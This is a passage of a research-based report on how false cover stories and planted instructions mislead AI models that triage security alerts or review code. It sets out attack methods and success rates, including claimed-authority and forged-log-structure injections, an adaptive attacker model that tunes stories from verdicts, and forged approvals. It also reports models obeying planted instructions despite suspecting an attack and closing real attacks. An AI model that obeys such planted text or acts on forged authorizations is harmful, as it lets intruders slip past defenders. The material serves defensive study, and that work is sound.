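Yang and colleagues offer some evidence of how much weight analysts *should* give to timing. The successful attacks at the supercomputing center began fairly evenly across the week, with slightly more on Saturdays. More began outside working hours than during them, but the researchers counted 14 hours of each day as off-hours, so attacks at random times would have shown the same pattern. They found no evidence that attackers had chosen those hours deliberately, and suggested that some may have been working normal hours in another time zone. At this SOC,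 a login in the middle of a working day was therefore not guaranteed to be legitimate.

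## False claims compared with hidden instructions

An intruder can mislead a model investigator with a false claim, just as a forged ticket can lead a human analyst to close an alert. The intruder can also try to give the model orders, because a language model may obey an instruction that it finds in a log. Such an instruction is called a prompt injection. A cover story contains no instruction and only gives a false reason to think that the activity is legitimate. Most protection against prompt injection works by detecting instructions or discouraging the model from following them, so it may do little against a cover story.

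### Tools, people and models

Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, studied planted evidence in digital forensics, where investigators examine seized computers and phones. They distinguish deterministic tools, such as a program that extracts files from a disk by fixed rules, from human examiners, who interpret and judge the evidence. They put language models in a third category because a model also interprets the evidence but can follow instructions it contains.

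An examiner who opens a document won't notice white text on a white page, but a tool may extract that text and pass it to the model. Breitinger and colleagues call this difference a perception gap. A cover story in a change ticket doesn't need such a gap, because the ticket is normally in plain view.

A suspect who doesn't destroy the evidence, hide it or overload the reader has two other options, modification and injection. In modification, the suspect plants false or misleading content, and the reader works normally but reaches the wrong conclusion. The content can be genuine, like a real receipt that supports a false alibi. An intruder who cites a real ticket for somebody else's job does much the same. In injection, the content takes control of what the reader does. The suspect exploits a software flaw if the reader is a tool, and usually plants an instruction if it is a model. A file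 can misinform a person, but a person has no comparable reason to obey it.

### One note read in two ways

Suppose a company asks a language model to list the unreviewed invoices in a shared folder. Someone has falsely written in a note attached to one invoice that a colleague has already reviewed it.

An accountant would read the note as a claim, and might believe it or check the review log for the colleague's name. A model may also read it as a claim, and leave the invoice off the list because it believes something false. But it may instead treat the note as an order to skip the invoice. Breitinger and colleagues give a very similar sentence as an example, and point out that nobody can fully predict which way a model will interpret it.

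The invoice is missing from the list either way, so the company can't tell from the list whether the model believed the note or followed it as an order. It could learn more by asking for the total value of all the invoices, which doesn't depend on whether anyone has reviewed them. A model that had only believed the note should include the invoice, while one that took the note as an order might still leave it out. The company could also show the model the review log, which has no entry for that invoice. This ought to correct a false belief but may not affect a model that is following an order. Neither test is conclusive. For example, a model might trust the note more than the log.

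A model can also follow a hidden instruction without believing it is legitimate. In one of Breitinger and colleagues' experiments, a planted note contained an instruction to contact a web address before answering. The model considered that the note might be an attack but contacted the address anyway.

### When the model can check the claim

In another experiment, a single live run, Breitinger and colleagues placed two photographs of rhinoceroses and a text note on a disk image, a file that reproduces the contents of a disk. The note imitated a report from picture-recognition software, identified the animals as triceratopses and told the reader to disregard the earlier label. The researchers then asked Gemma 4 12B, a small model running on their own computer, whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos. It answered no.

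The note combined a false claim with an instruction, so the run doesn't show which one changed the answer. The model cited the note as its reason, so an attentive examiner could have opened the photographs and seen the mistake. The model could not view them because the software connecting it to the case returned every file as text. When the researchers gave it a tool for viewing images, it reported that the note contradicted the photographs. This worked for only one of the two models they tried.

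Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found models hard to mislead when their input included the contrary evidence. Thornton wrote 100 short programs, each with one known security flaw, and added comments such as a false claim that a security team had already audited the code. Eight models looked for the flaws. The comments changed detection rates by about five percentage points at most, sometimes upward, and no model's change was statistically significant. Some comments also told the reviewer not to report the flaw, so this test also mixed claims with instructions. Thornton did not tailor the comments to a particular model, as a determined attacker might.

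A code reviewer can see the flaw whatever the comment claims, but the log entry in the file-server alert doesn't show whether anyone had permitted the activity. Thornton's result is therefore reassuring about claims that a model can check against the material it is given, but much less reassuring about claims of authorization.

### Claimed authority in log entries

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested planted text in a setting closer to a SOC. For each condition, they generated 200 artificial log entries, 120 of them malicious, and added text to one field that an attacker could write to in each malicious entry. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, then classified the entries, summarized them or recommended a response.

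Some of the planted texts were direct commands to ignore earlier instructions and call the entry harmless. Others were made to look like messages from someone in charge of security. A third group imitated the end of the log followed by a finished verdict. Pandey and Bhujang also disguised commands as encoded data, but this never worked.

The experiment tested a model with no defense and with each of three defenses. The first defense marked each field's content as untrusted data. The second added a keyword filter to that marking, and the third instead added a fixed set of permitted answers. The table gives the share of malicious entries whose planted text succeeded.

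| Planted text and task | No defense | Marking | Marking and keyword filter | Marking and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command, classification | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claimed authority, classification | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Forged structure, classification | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Claimed authority, summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Forged structure, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |

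In classification, the planted text succeeded if the model labeled an attack benign. Every condition included planted text, so Pandey and Bhujang did not directly measure how often the model would have made that mistake without it. The 0% success rate for direct commands suggests that it rarely would have, although a blatant command may itself make an entry look suspicious.

A summary counted as a success for the attacker if it accepted the planted text, left out the attack or reached a benign conclusion that the log contradicted. The researchers found no explicit benign label in any of the undefended summaries affected by forged structure, so software that checked only for such labels would have missed them. A bad summary does the most damage when the verdict depends on it, as in the workflow that Eilertsen and colleagues built.

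All of these texts still tell the model what to conclude. Those that claim authority attach a false rank to the verdict they request, and those with forged structure supply a ready-made verdict. A pure cover story would mention an approval or planned work and let the model draw its own conclusion, so the 68% and 96% don't measure how well cover stories work. The false rank evidently made a large difference to this model, since direct commands for the same verdict always failed. A researcher would have to plant the rank and the request separately to learn whether the rank alone would have been enough. Canale later tested cover stories without instructions, and some made models close attack cases.

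The failure of direct commands may not carry over to other models either. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in logs and succeeded 83.4% of the time on average against three undefended commercial models. Their goals also included raising false alarms and extracting information, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Layered defenses left 8.4% residual vulnerability, but that figure is also for planted instructions.

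### Why defenses against instructions miss false claims

Database software can keep commands separate from data, so that it never runs a customer's name as a command. Language models have no such boundary because they only predict the next piece of text, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers can mark some input as data or train the model to give it less authority, but he doubts this will ever eliminate prompt injection.

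Even a perfect separation between instructions and data would not reveal that a ticket is forged. An investigator is supposed to read tickets as data and consider them when reaching a verdict, so a model that never followed instructions in a ticket could still base its verdict on the ticket's false claims.

Detectors have the same limitation. Breitinger and colleagues cite DataSentinel, which gives a model a test instruction and raises an alarm if the incoming text makes the model abandon it. A ticket that only describes planned work gives the model no reason to abandon the instruction. *CommandSans* (2025) presents a filter that deletes words that instruct an AI system, so it would leave a plain statement untouched. According to *PARSE* (2026), it is unclear whether this kind of filter works on attacks with no instruction-like wording.

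Some filters delete claims as well. The filter in *VIGIL* (2026) strips tool descriptions of statements that something is locked or unavailable, and the one in *SPILLWAY* (2026) removes claims that a payee's account has changed. Both delete these claims whether or not they are true. That may be acceptable for a payment assistant, which can ask the user to confirm the account. In a SOC, a filter that deleted every mention of an approval would also delete the genuine approvals that analysts need to dismiss benign triggers. It couldn't keep only the genuine ones, because a forged approval can match a real one word for word. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly compares screening input for sophisticated attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

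In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) measured how unevenly these defenses work. They built 90 cases in which an AI agent does office, software or marketplace tasks. In one case, a buyer wants a refund of $1,074.99, but the platform's record authorizes only $899.99. The researchers kept the harmful outcome the same and varied the planted text, which could be a request for the larger refund, a false description of what the recorded amount covers, or a false claim that the larger amount was authorized. The table shows average attack success across five models.

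| Defense | Asks for a harmful outcome | Misinterprets a record | Misstates the current facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% | 18.6% |
| Marking retrieved content as data | 12.7% | 11.5% | 18.9% |
| Repeating the user's request | 6.3% | 7.4% | 15.8% |
| Removing suspected injections | 2.4% | 9.5% | 12.1% |

The columns don't separate instructions from claims perfectly, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the texts by the belief they targeted, not by their grammar. But most texts in the first column were requests, and most in the last were claims. Removing suspected injections made the requests succeed about five sixths less often, but the false facts only about a third less often. These cases were also easier than many alerts, because the user had always specified which record or procedure should decide, whereas a SOC may never have told its model whether a ticket outranks a typed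 justification.

Filtering can even make attacks more likely to succeed. *StateFence* (2026) reports test attacks on models that triage alerts for defenders, including attacks spread over several harmless-looking fields. Filtering alone raised the success rate on all four models, and on Claude it rose from 53% to 73%. This may be because a filter removes the most suspicious text and leaves an alert that looks cleaner. Policy checks without the filter reduced the rate on Claude to 17%.

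Restrictions on an agent's tools may not help much either, because a triage model that wrongly closes an alert is using a tool it needs for its job. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one such defense only lowered average attack success from 17.0% to 15.4%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest asking whether a source has the authority to settle the decision, however its text is worded. They define prompt injection as any attempt to influence a decision outside the source's authority, which is broader than defining it as text that the model obeys. Their test would catch a program whose command line mentions an approval, because whoever runs a program can't approve it by typing that it was approved. It would not catch a forged ticket in the real ticket system, because the organization records its approvals there. Zhang and colleagues class a false claim from a source with the proper authority as misinformation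 and expect that detecting it will usually require independent evidence.

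## Experiments on cover stories and language-model investigators

Few researchers have measured how often a false claim without an accompanying instruction leads a model investigator to close an alert. Canale ran the most direct test, in a simulated company with its own staff, services and intruders.

### The simulated company

The company has 200 people and 343 managed devices. Its staff use 16 internal applications and run 23 services on 166 machines. Canale modeled its systems on Google's public descriptions of its own infrastructure. The systems produce about 415,000 log events a day from 35 sources, including logins, approvals, emergency access and the commands that programs run.

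Canale added 26 types of attack, along with legitimate work that resembles them. Engineers use emergency access during incidents, backups copy large amounts of data at night, and profilers inspect running programs much as some attack tools do. The two-day test runs also included a product launch, a reorganization and a holiday. The models therefore had many benign triggers to dismiss, as they would in a real SOC.

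For each alert, the model received the name of the person, device or service concerned, a risk score, and up to 25 of the events behind the alert. For a person, the input also included their role, team, usual working hours and on-call status. For a service, the input also included the responsible team, the services it normally contacted and whether it was allowed to send data outside. The model answered "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gave its confidence. An answer of "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

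Canale's instructions told the models that suspicious-looking activity is often legitimate, for example emergency access during an incident. They also told the models to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction, so the models already had the usual warning against prompt injection.

None of the 35 log sources was a change-ticket system, so if an event included a ticket number, the model couldn't look up the ticket. The experiment resembles a SOC whose model has information about the staff and their machines but no access to the records of approved work.

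### Attacks closed without a cover story

Both models that Canale tested closed many alerts about attacks that had no cover story. In one two-day run, both reviewed the same 59 alerts containing events from an attack. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small and cheap Google model, closed 31 of them. Gemini 4, a stronger model that Canale ran at low reasoning effort, closed 21. Of the 39 attacks that the detectors had caught in that run, flash-lite erased 17 and Gemini 4 erased 12. A tenth of the fields that attackers could write to contained fixed instruction-like text, but Canale's separate test of such text suggests that it made little difference.

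Both models also closed about 90% of the false alarms, which is why a SOC might want to use them. Information about people and devices helped them keep attacks open. Without it, flash-lite let through about as many false alarms but kept only 21% of all the attacks in the run open, instead of 30%.

To test cover stories, Canale took from three runs the 46 attack cases in which the intruder could write to at least one field. With no planted text, flash-lite closed 19 of the 46, and Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28, the most cases its budget allowed. These rates are not a fair comparison of reliability because the two models did not face the same set of cases. Flash-lite's rate was about three times Gemini 4's, but the gap was smaller on the 59 alerts they shared.

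Models can also be too suspicious, rather than too ready to close alerts. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on system logs from 51 scenarios, some of them attacks and some ordinary use. The models tended to report many kinds of harmless activity as attacks. Canale's instructions may explain part of the difference, since a model told that innocent explanations are common will probably accept more of them. Anand and colleagues also found that the same change of prompt could help one model and harm another. A SOC therefore has to measure how its own model, with its own instructions, judges alerts without a cover story before it can tell how much a cover story adds.

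The logs that Anand and colleagues used contained no planted false explanations, which is normal for tests of this kind. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 25 incidents and 135 alerts, but assumed that the evidence was intact. A model could therefore do very well on either benchmark and still accept a forged approval.

### Fixed instructions and adaptive stories

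Canale first tried fixed text that told the model what to do, including commands to call the alert harmless, a fake tool call and a request to turn off alerting. Canale compared each case with an identical one without the text. When the text filled every writable field of the attack's own events, it hurt the intruder more than it helped. Because of it, flash-lite closed one case but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and tended to label the altered cases malicious.

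Canale then used a second model, also flash-lite, as the intruder. It attacked only the cases that the target model had not already closed. For each case, it wrote a short text to add to fields an attacker can write to, such as a program's path or command line, a typed justification, the title of a code change or the User-Agent. It saw only the verdict, not the reasons for it, and tried again if the case stayed open. The table shows the running total of closed cases, with counts calculated from Canale's percentages.

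| Target model | Closed with no planted text | Cases attacked | Closed after one attempt | Closed after four | Closed after eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 19 of 46 | 27 | 6 (22%) | 10 (37%) | 15 (56%) |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 24 | 4 (17%) | 4 (17%) | Not tested |

These results are for the models alone, without the closing policy that Canale also tested. The successful texts were cover stories, not instructions. Some claimed that a named team had approved a debugging session or a network check. Others made a command look like a routine health check, described the activity as automated testing or maintenance, or claimed that the intruder had notified security staff. Three of Canale's six published examples include a ticket number. Two do not claim approval and only make the program look like a standard tool.

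In one of the six, the intruder used emergency access when there was no incident and gave routine maintenance as the reason. Gemini 4 closed the case, although routine maintenance is a poor reason to use emergency access and an analyst could have questioned it without looking up any records.

The six examples don't show which kind of story works best, because Canale published only successes and did not count attempts by type. The attacking model could also put its text in several fields of the same case, so it is hard to tell which field mattered.

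Sophena Wilson of Microsoft describes an experiment better suited to that question in *The Weight of Evidence*, a poster presented at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. Wilson built a triage agent, sorted evidence tampering into four types, and altered exactly one artifact in each trial. A single field under the attacker's control could change the verdict while the agent's reasoning still looked coherent, so the work would have looked good to a reviewer. Wilson recommends monitoring the cases an agent closes silently before the noisy ones it escalates.

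Wilson's abstract gives no success rates and doesn't name the four types. It also describes agents as unable to reliably tell evidence from instructions, so some of the altered artifacts may have contained instructions. The poster supports Canale's finding that a small change can be enough, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### How much the stories helped the intruder

Repeated attempts helped against flash-lite, where nine of the 15 closures came after the first attempt had failed. Against Gemini 4, the attacking model made three more attempts on each of the 20 cases remaining after the first round, and all 60 failed. Flash-lite wrote the stories for both targets, so a stronger attacking model might have done better.

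Real intruders seldom see a SOC's verdicts. They might guess that an alert had been closed if nobody cut off their access, or they could rehearse against the same commercial model before the attack. An intruder who can do neither has one attempt, so the first-attempt figures are more realistic. Those figures come from very few cases, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 40% for flash-lite and from 7% to 36% for Gemini 4.

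Some of Gemini 4's four closures may not have been due to the stories. Canale found that Gemini 4 sometimes gives different verdicts on the same alert. In the test of fixed instructions, about 10% of verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to the planted text. A fair comparison would have required showing Gemini 4 the 24 cases again with no story and counting how many it closed.

The models classified the case as malicious in about 85% of the attempts against flash-lite and 81% of those against Gemini 4. An intruder who repeatedly tried new stories on a live system would therefore generate a series of alerts that analysts could connect.

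Canale never added stories to the 19 cases that flash-lite had closed by itself. If a story can make a model more suspicious, adding one might have reopened some of these cases, as the fixed instructions reopened three. So it is uncertain whether an intruder who can't see the verdicts would gain anything by planting a story in every attack.

Another of Canale's tests gives a rough measure of how well these stories work on a model they weren't written for. Canale took 227 stories that the attacking model had written for the two Gemini models and tried them on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that Canale had trained for triage. This test included cases that the target would have closed anyway. One trained version closed 28% of cases without the stories and 36% to 40% with them. Another version, which Canale had trained further by rewarding correct verdicts, closed 15% without them and 13% to 21%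 with them. The stories therefore raised the closure rate by at most about 12 percentage points, and sometimes not at all.

Choosing the best story for each case helped the intruder much more. The second version closed 5 of 34 cases with no planted text, but 11 if the intruder could pick whichever borrowed story worked. The danger seems greatest when an intruder can find out which story will succeed.

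### False claims in code review

Researchers have tested false claims more often on models that review program code. Thornton added misleading comments to code and found no statistically significant effect on any of eight models, which is the main evidence that such claims are weak. The comments falsely said that the code had been audited, cited invented ticket numbers, or said that controls elsewhere made the code safe.

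Individual verdicts did change, but about equally often in each direction. With the comments added, Llama 3.3 70B missed 12 flaws that it had found without them and found 11 that it had missed. Claude Opus 4.6 found 94 of the 100 flaws with the comments and 95 without them, while DeepSeek Chat found 93 with them and 89 without. However, the comments in one program misled three of the five commercial models. The flaw was in a multi-step Java access check, and finding it required inferring information that the code didn't state. One program is weak evidence, but a false assurance might well be more persuasive when the reader can't easily see the flaw.

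Thornton also tried more elaborate forgeries, including review records with named reviewers and formal approvals. They worked no better than the simple comments, but Thornton tested them on only 30 programs. These programs were easier than average, and none were in Java, the language in which the models did worst.

In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) obtained very different results by letting the attacker adapt. They used 125 newly written C and C++ functions, each containing a null-pointer error, a mistake that can crash a program. Four detectors built on language models checked the functions. An attacking model read each detector's explanation and looked for the assumption its verdict depended on. It then wrote a comment giving a false reason to reject that assumption, such as a claim that another part of the program always supplied a valid value. It could present the claim in ten styles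 and revise each version over five rounds.

The comments reversed 91% to 100% of the detectors' correct verdicts. A fixed one-line comment claiming that the value in question was safe reversed only 3% to 17%.

That comparison exaggerates the value of reading the explanations, because the adaptive attacker had many more attempts. A narrower comparison uses only the one style of the ten that, like the fixed comment, was a single-line note. Across the four detectors, the fixed comment reversed 39 of 438 correct verdicts (9%). Notes that the attacking model wrote after reading the detector's explanation reversed 32% at the first attempt, and 69% after revisions in which it could also see which comments had worked in other styles. Knowing the detector's reasons evidently helped a great deal, even with one short note.

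More official-looking evidence was not always more persuasive. After revision, invented output from code-analysis tools reversed 70% to 74% of verdicts, but invented test results reversed only 46%, fewer than a plain note did. One detector's output included the objection that passing tests might not cover every situation. The most successful style, a false step-by-step security analysis, reversed 81%. It gave the detector a complete argument built on a false premise, and the detector often continued the argument without checking the premise.

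Telling the detectors to distrust comments substantially helped only one of the four. The adaptive attacker's rate of reversed verdicts fell from 96% to 42% on that detector, but the attacker still reversed at least 93% of verdicts on each of the others. Wu and Nita-Rotaru got much better results when a separate model deleted every comment it could not confirm from the visible code. Fewer than 3% of the attacker's comments then succeeded. But they tested this filter with comments from the earlier attacks and didn't let the attacker adapt to it. In a SOC, the filter would also delete genuine approvals.

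*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing a forged approval, and it gave the attacker no feedback. The researchers reversed real security fixes so that the flaws returned, then asked eight review agents to approve or reject the changes. They submitted the same code with 15 kinds of misleading description. Some made claims the agents could check against the code, such as a list of new tests that weren't there. Others cited things the agents could not check, including earlier reviews that had never happened.

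Claims of earlier approval were among the most successful. The weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of the harmful changes that came with such a claim. GPT-5.4-nano often noticed when promised tests were missing, but accepted the same code when the description said colleagues had already agreed to it. The strongest agents, built on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still rejected most harmful changes. In about a quarter of its reviews, Claude Opus 4.7 also pointed out that someone seemed to be trying to deceive it.

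Melo and colleagues first discarded every submission that two weaker models both rejected, which made the remaining cases unusually difficult and lowered the rejection rates. They also included no honest or neutral description for comparison, so the experiment shows that some stories work better than others, but not how much each increases an agent's usual error rate.

Some attackers already write text for language models to read. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found scripts on its own platform containing text meant to manipulate its detection systems. Mitchell's *Cloudflare warns of AI code review prompt injection* (2026) reports that Cloudflare then tested seven models on 100 malicious or abusive scripts. Cloudflare describes the planted text as hidden instructions, so this isn't evidence that intruders are using cover stories on models.

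### Why the results differ

The question put to the model may help explain why Thornton's comments failed and Canale's stories sometimes succeeded. The type of work doesn't explain it, because false claims also worked in the other two studies of code review. Thornton asked models to list security flaws and counted a flaw as found if the answer contained a suitable keyword, so a model could mention the flaw, accept the excuse in the comment, and still get credit. Melo and colleagues asked for a decision to approve or reject and did not mention security. Alert triage also ends in a decision, so a model can describe the suspicious activity correctly and still close the alert.

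Whether the model can check the claim also seems to matter. The review agents caught false claims more often when the code contradicted them, and Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attacker chose claims about things outside the visible code. But some of Thornton's comments described protections elsewhere that the models couldn't see, and those also failed. The models could still report the flawed code in front of them, whatever protected it elsewhere. An alert seldom contains similar evidence for checking a false claim of permission.

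Feedback makes an attack much stronger, but it isn't essential. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's fixed comment mostly failed, as Thornton's had, while the adaptive ones mostly worked. But even without feedback, claims of earlier approval misled the weaker agents in Melo and colleagues' study, and a few of Canale's stories worked on the first attempt.

Stronger models offer some protection, but the evidence is mixed. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's detectors used small or fairly old models, including GPT-4o, which may have made them easier to mislead. However, the weakest model in Thornton's experiment, which found only 53% of the flaws to begin with, was no more affected by the comments than the best one.

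No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so assigning each a precise share of the effect would be guesswork. Most plausibly, a false claim of approval works mainly when the model has to judge whether something is acceptable and can't check the claim, and feedback then helps the attacker find the right wording. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same alerts and cover stories with and without access to a ticket system.

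### Which artifacts researchers have tested

Most of the experimental evidence concerns text that an intruder can type into an event or a code change. The table lists the main kinds of supporting evidence and whether any of these experiments planted a false version of each.

| Artifact | Tested on models? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Program path or command line that suggests debugging, diagnostics or a health check | Yes, in alerts (Canale) | Some successes |
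| Typed reason that mentions approval, maintenance or a ticket number | Yes, in alerts (Canale) | Some successes against both Gemini models |
| User-Agent label | Yes, in alerts (Canale) | No separate result |
| Claim that colleagues had already approved a change | Yes, in code review (Melo and colleagues) | Often misled weaker agents; the strongest mostly resisted |
| Comment claiming a security audit | Yes, in code review (Thornton) | No significant effect |
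| Invented results from tests or analysis tools | Yes, in code review (Wu and Nita-Rotaru) | Reversed 46% to 74% of verdicts after revision |
| Forged ticket inside the organization's ticket system | No | |
| Forged notice of a penetration test, or false confirmation from its contact person | No | |
| Account or computer named to suggest a tester | No | |
| Remote monitoring and management (RMM) software that the IT department also uses | No | |
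| Activity timed to fit a maintenance window | No | |
| Traffic from an approved scanner's address | No | |
| Earlier alerts that analysts closed as harmless | No | |

Wilson's experiment may cover some of the untested rows, but the abstract doesn't identify the artifacts. Canale's simulation could help with timing, because it already gives the model each person's working hours and on-call status. However, the attacking model could change only text, not when the attack took place.

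The forged ticket is the most important gap. Canale's intruder could type a ticket number, but no such ticket existed. A model with access to the ticket system might have rejected the story after finding no matching record. If the intruder had created that record, the same search could have made the model more confident that the work was legitimate.

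## Checking a claimed authorization against independent records

An investigator who finds a ticket or a test notice still has to establish that someone with the right to approve the work actually did so. If the intruder can write to the system that holds the record, another search there may only return more of the intruder's own claims. The confirmation has to come from a person or record that the suspect account can't influence. The same five steps work for a test and for a change:

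1. Write down exactly what the claim is: who is doing what, on which machine, when, and with whose approval.
2. Find the person or system with the authority to approve that work.
3. Reach them through a channel that the suspect account doesn't control.
4. Compare the worker, the machine, the action and the time with the approved scope.
5. Investigate anything outside that scope as a possible attack.

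### A claimed penetration test

Suppose the analyst handling the file-server alert contacts the account's owner, who replies that a testing firm is using the account for an approved test. That reply is too vague to check, so the analyst should ask which firm and tester are involved, what the tester did on the server, and who ordered the test. The questions shouldn't contain the answers, because an impostor can agree to anything the analyst suggests.

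Only the client can confirm that it ordered a test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide SP 800-115, *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), recommends a written plan for every test. All parties sign the plan, which lists the systems the testers may attack, the systems they must leave alone, the permitted and prohibited activities, and the addresses the testers will work from. If some of the systems are on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing too. The Iowa courthouse dispute arose from a similar problem, because the state courts had ordered a test of a building that the county controlled.

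The plan also lists current details for the test's main contact, and the analyst should call that number, not one the supposed tester provides. Scarfone and colleagues suggest giving testers a one- or two-page letter that names someone in the client's security group. A forged letter could name an accomplice, so the analyst should look up the contact separately. Email and chat are poor ways to confirm a test, because an intruder may be reading them. In CISA's exercise with two SOCs, the red team read one security team's email.

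The analyst should then ask what the testers did on the server at about two o'clock. They should be able to answer from their activity log, which according to Scarfone and colleagues should record at least the time, the tester's name, both machines' addresses, the tool and the command. An invented comparison might look like this:

| Detail | Approved scope | What the company's own logs show | Within scope? |
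|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Two named employees of the hired firm | An account the client issued to one of them | Yes |
| Source | Two listed addresses | One of those addresses | Yes |
| Machine | Four file servers; payroll database excluded | A file server, then the payroll database | Only the file server |
| Action | Collecting credentials; no copying of business data | Credentials read, then payroll records copied | Only the credentials |
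| Time | Weeknights, 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. | 2:00 and 2:20 a.m. on a Wednesday | Yes |

If the testers' log contains the file-server command, the test explains that alert. Nothing explains the payroll copy yet, so the analyst should open an incident for it and ask the testers whether they made the copy.

The testers may confirm that they made the copy and say the client had widened the scope. The analyst should ask for the record of that change and check that it predates the copy. Under NIST's guide, permission to depart from the plan should come from the original signatory or the person in command, normally in writing. If there is no such record, the testers have exceeded their permission and should stop until the client decides what to do.

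If the testers say the activity wasn't theirs, somebody else may be using their machine or account. Scarfone and colleagues advise testers who find a real intruder to report the intrusion immediately and stop work on the affected systems while the organization responds.

Tests can also leave access behind. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a red team that got in through a web shell, a script for controlling a web server remotely, left over from an earlier program in which the organization invited outsiders to report security flaws. The red team immediately told its contacts in the organization. An intruder could have found the same web shell, and an analyst who traced it to the earlier program would have learned where it came from but not who was using it.

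### Asking about a secret test

Deconfliction means finding out whether activity belongs to an authorized test. It is harder when the SOC isn't supposed to know about the test. According to NIST's guide, some organizations appoint a trusted third party to mediate between testers, management and defenders, and to make sure the defenders verify that an attack is real before they start countermeasures.

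European financial regulators have set out the arrangement in more detail. The European Central Bank (ECB)'s *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) gives guidance on tests in which a red team attacks a financial institution's live systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected institutions to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the binding details.

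Under the regulation, a small control team inside the institution runs the test. The only others who may know about it are the institution's management body, the testers, the firm that researches likely attackers, and the supervising authority. The SOC belongs to the blue team, the defenders who don't know about the test, so its analysts don't know there is a control team to ask. They escalate the alert as they would any other. Under the ECB's framework, the control team has trusted contacts at the top of the escalation chain, and it hears about the alert through them.

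The control team then consults the testers and proposes a way to continue in secret, which the authority's test managers must validate. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) advises the team to stop an escalation only if it would harm the business or draw in outsiders who can't take part, such as when the defenders are about to shut down critical servers or file a police report. In that case, the head of the control team should pause the test and deal with the escalation while revealing as little as possible.

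GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement* let managers at the software company ask directly, by submitting a request, whether the red team is responsible for something. Security directors can also ask in a private chat channel. If someone asks in one of the designated channels, the red team pauses all its secret work until it can give a definite answer. If the activity isn't the red team's, the person asking can keep the pause in place until the matter is resolved. If it is, the team follows a plan it made before the operation, which may be to continue in secret, continue openly, admit only to the activity in question, or stop altogether.

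If the red team has paused and someone is still typing commands on the server, the red team is probably not responsible. If the activity stops, that is weaker evidence that the red team was responsible, because an intruder may also have finished or taken a break.

GitLab's designated channels matter because its red team may log in as any employee whose password it finds, and may create false identities. A reassuring message from a colleague's account could therefore be part of the test, or come from a real intruder who has taken over the account. But the red team promises not to mislead the incident responders from its members' own accounts on official channels, so an answer from one of those accounts is more reliable, as long as nobody has taken it over.

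### When the answer is slow

An intruder can do a lot while an analyst waits for a reply. SpecterOps' *Deconfliction Tracking*, which documents a tool for managing tests, warns that late or inconclusive answers waste defenders' effort. The tool records when each request arrived and how long the testers took to give a final answer, so a client can see whether its procedure is fast enough for an incident.

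European guidance is meant to prevent delays by making people easier to reach. The ECB expects the head of a control team to spend 10 to 30 hours a week on a test during the attack phase, which leaves most of the week uncovered, and it wants a deputy available at all times. The *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (ECB, 2025) also requires contact details for every tester so the red team can always be reached. Expel, a company that monitors customers' systems, describes a simpler arrangement: its SOC had a direct line to the red team and quickly confirmed that some suspicious commands were the testers'.

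If nobody answers, the SOC should treat the activity as an attack, as Eye Security was ready to do when it called its customer. Scarfone and colleagues tell responders to follow their normal escalation procedure whether testers or a real attacker caused the incident.

An organization can decide in advance how long an analyst may wait for confirmation. Ten minutes might be acceptable for one employee's laptop but far too long for a server that holds administrators' credentials.

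### Does asking spoil the test?

The objection to letting a SOC check whether an attack is a test is that the test will never show how the SOC handles a real attack. The European Commission requires secrecy to keep conditions realistic, and an institution that improperly tells the defenders about its test may lose official recognition for it. Analysts who can always phone someone might also come to rely on the call instead of investigating.

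This is a strong argument against warning the SOC beforehand. It is weaker once the SOC has found something, because by then the test has measured whether the SOC could detect that activity. A small control group can answer a question about one machine without revealing the rest of the plan. Under one of GitLab's options, a trusted participant confirms only the activity in question, and the red team gives up its access to the systems involved as if the defenders had contained them. The test then continues elsewhere.

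CISA's exercise also continued after one SOC had cut off the red team. According to GRC Report, that SOC then caught and quarantined some of the red team's later activity.

If the control group tells the SOC that an attack is a test, the SOC's response won't show how well it would have contained and cleaned up after a real one. If the client wants to measure that, the control group can tell the SOC to treat the case as real. It should give the same instruction when the activity isn't the testers', so that the SOC can't tell from the instruction whether the attack is a test. The group also has to be ready to stop a response that would do serious damage.

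The control group must also check each alert with the testers before it reassures anyone. The EU regulation requires at least 12 weeks of active testing, and a real intruder could go unchallenged throughout that time if the group assumed that every alert came from the test. The regulation requires the testers to report progress at least weekly, but an alert needs to be checked sooner than that.

### A claimed change

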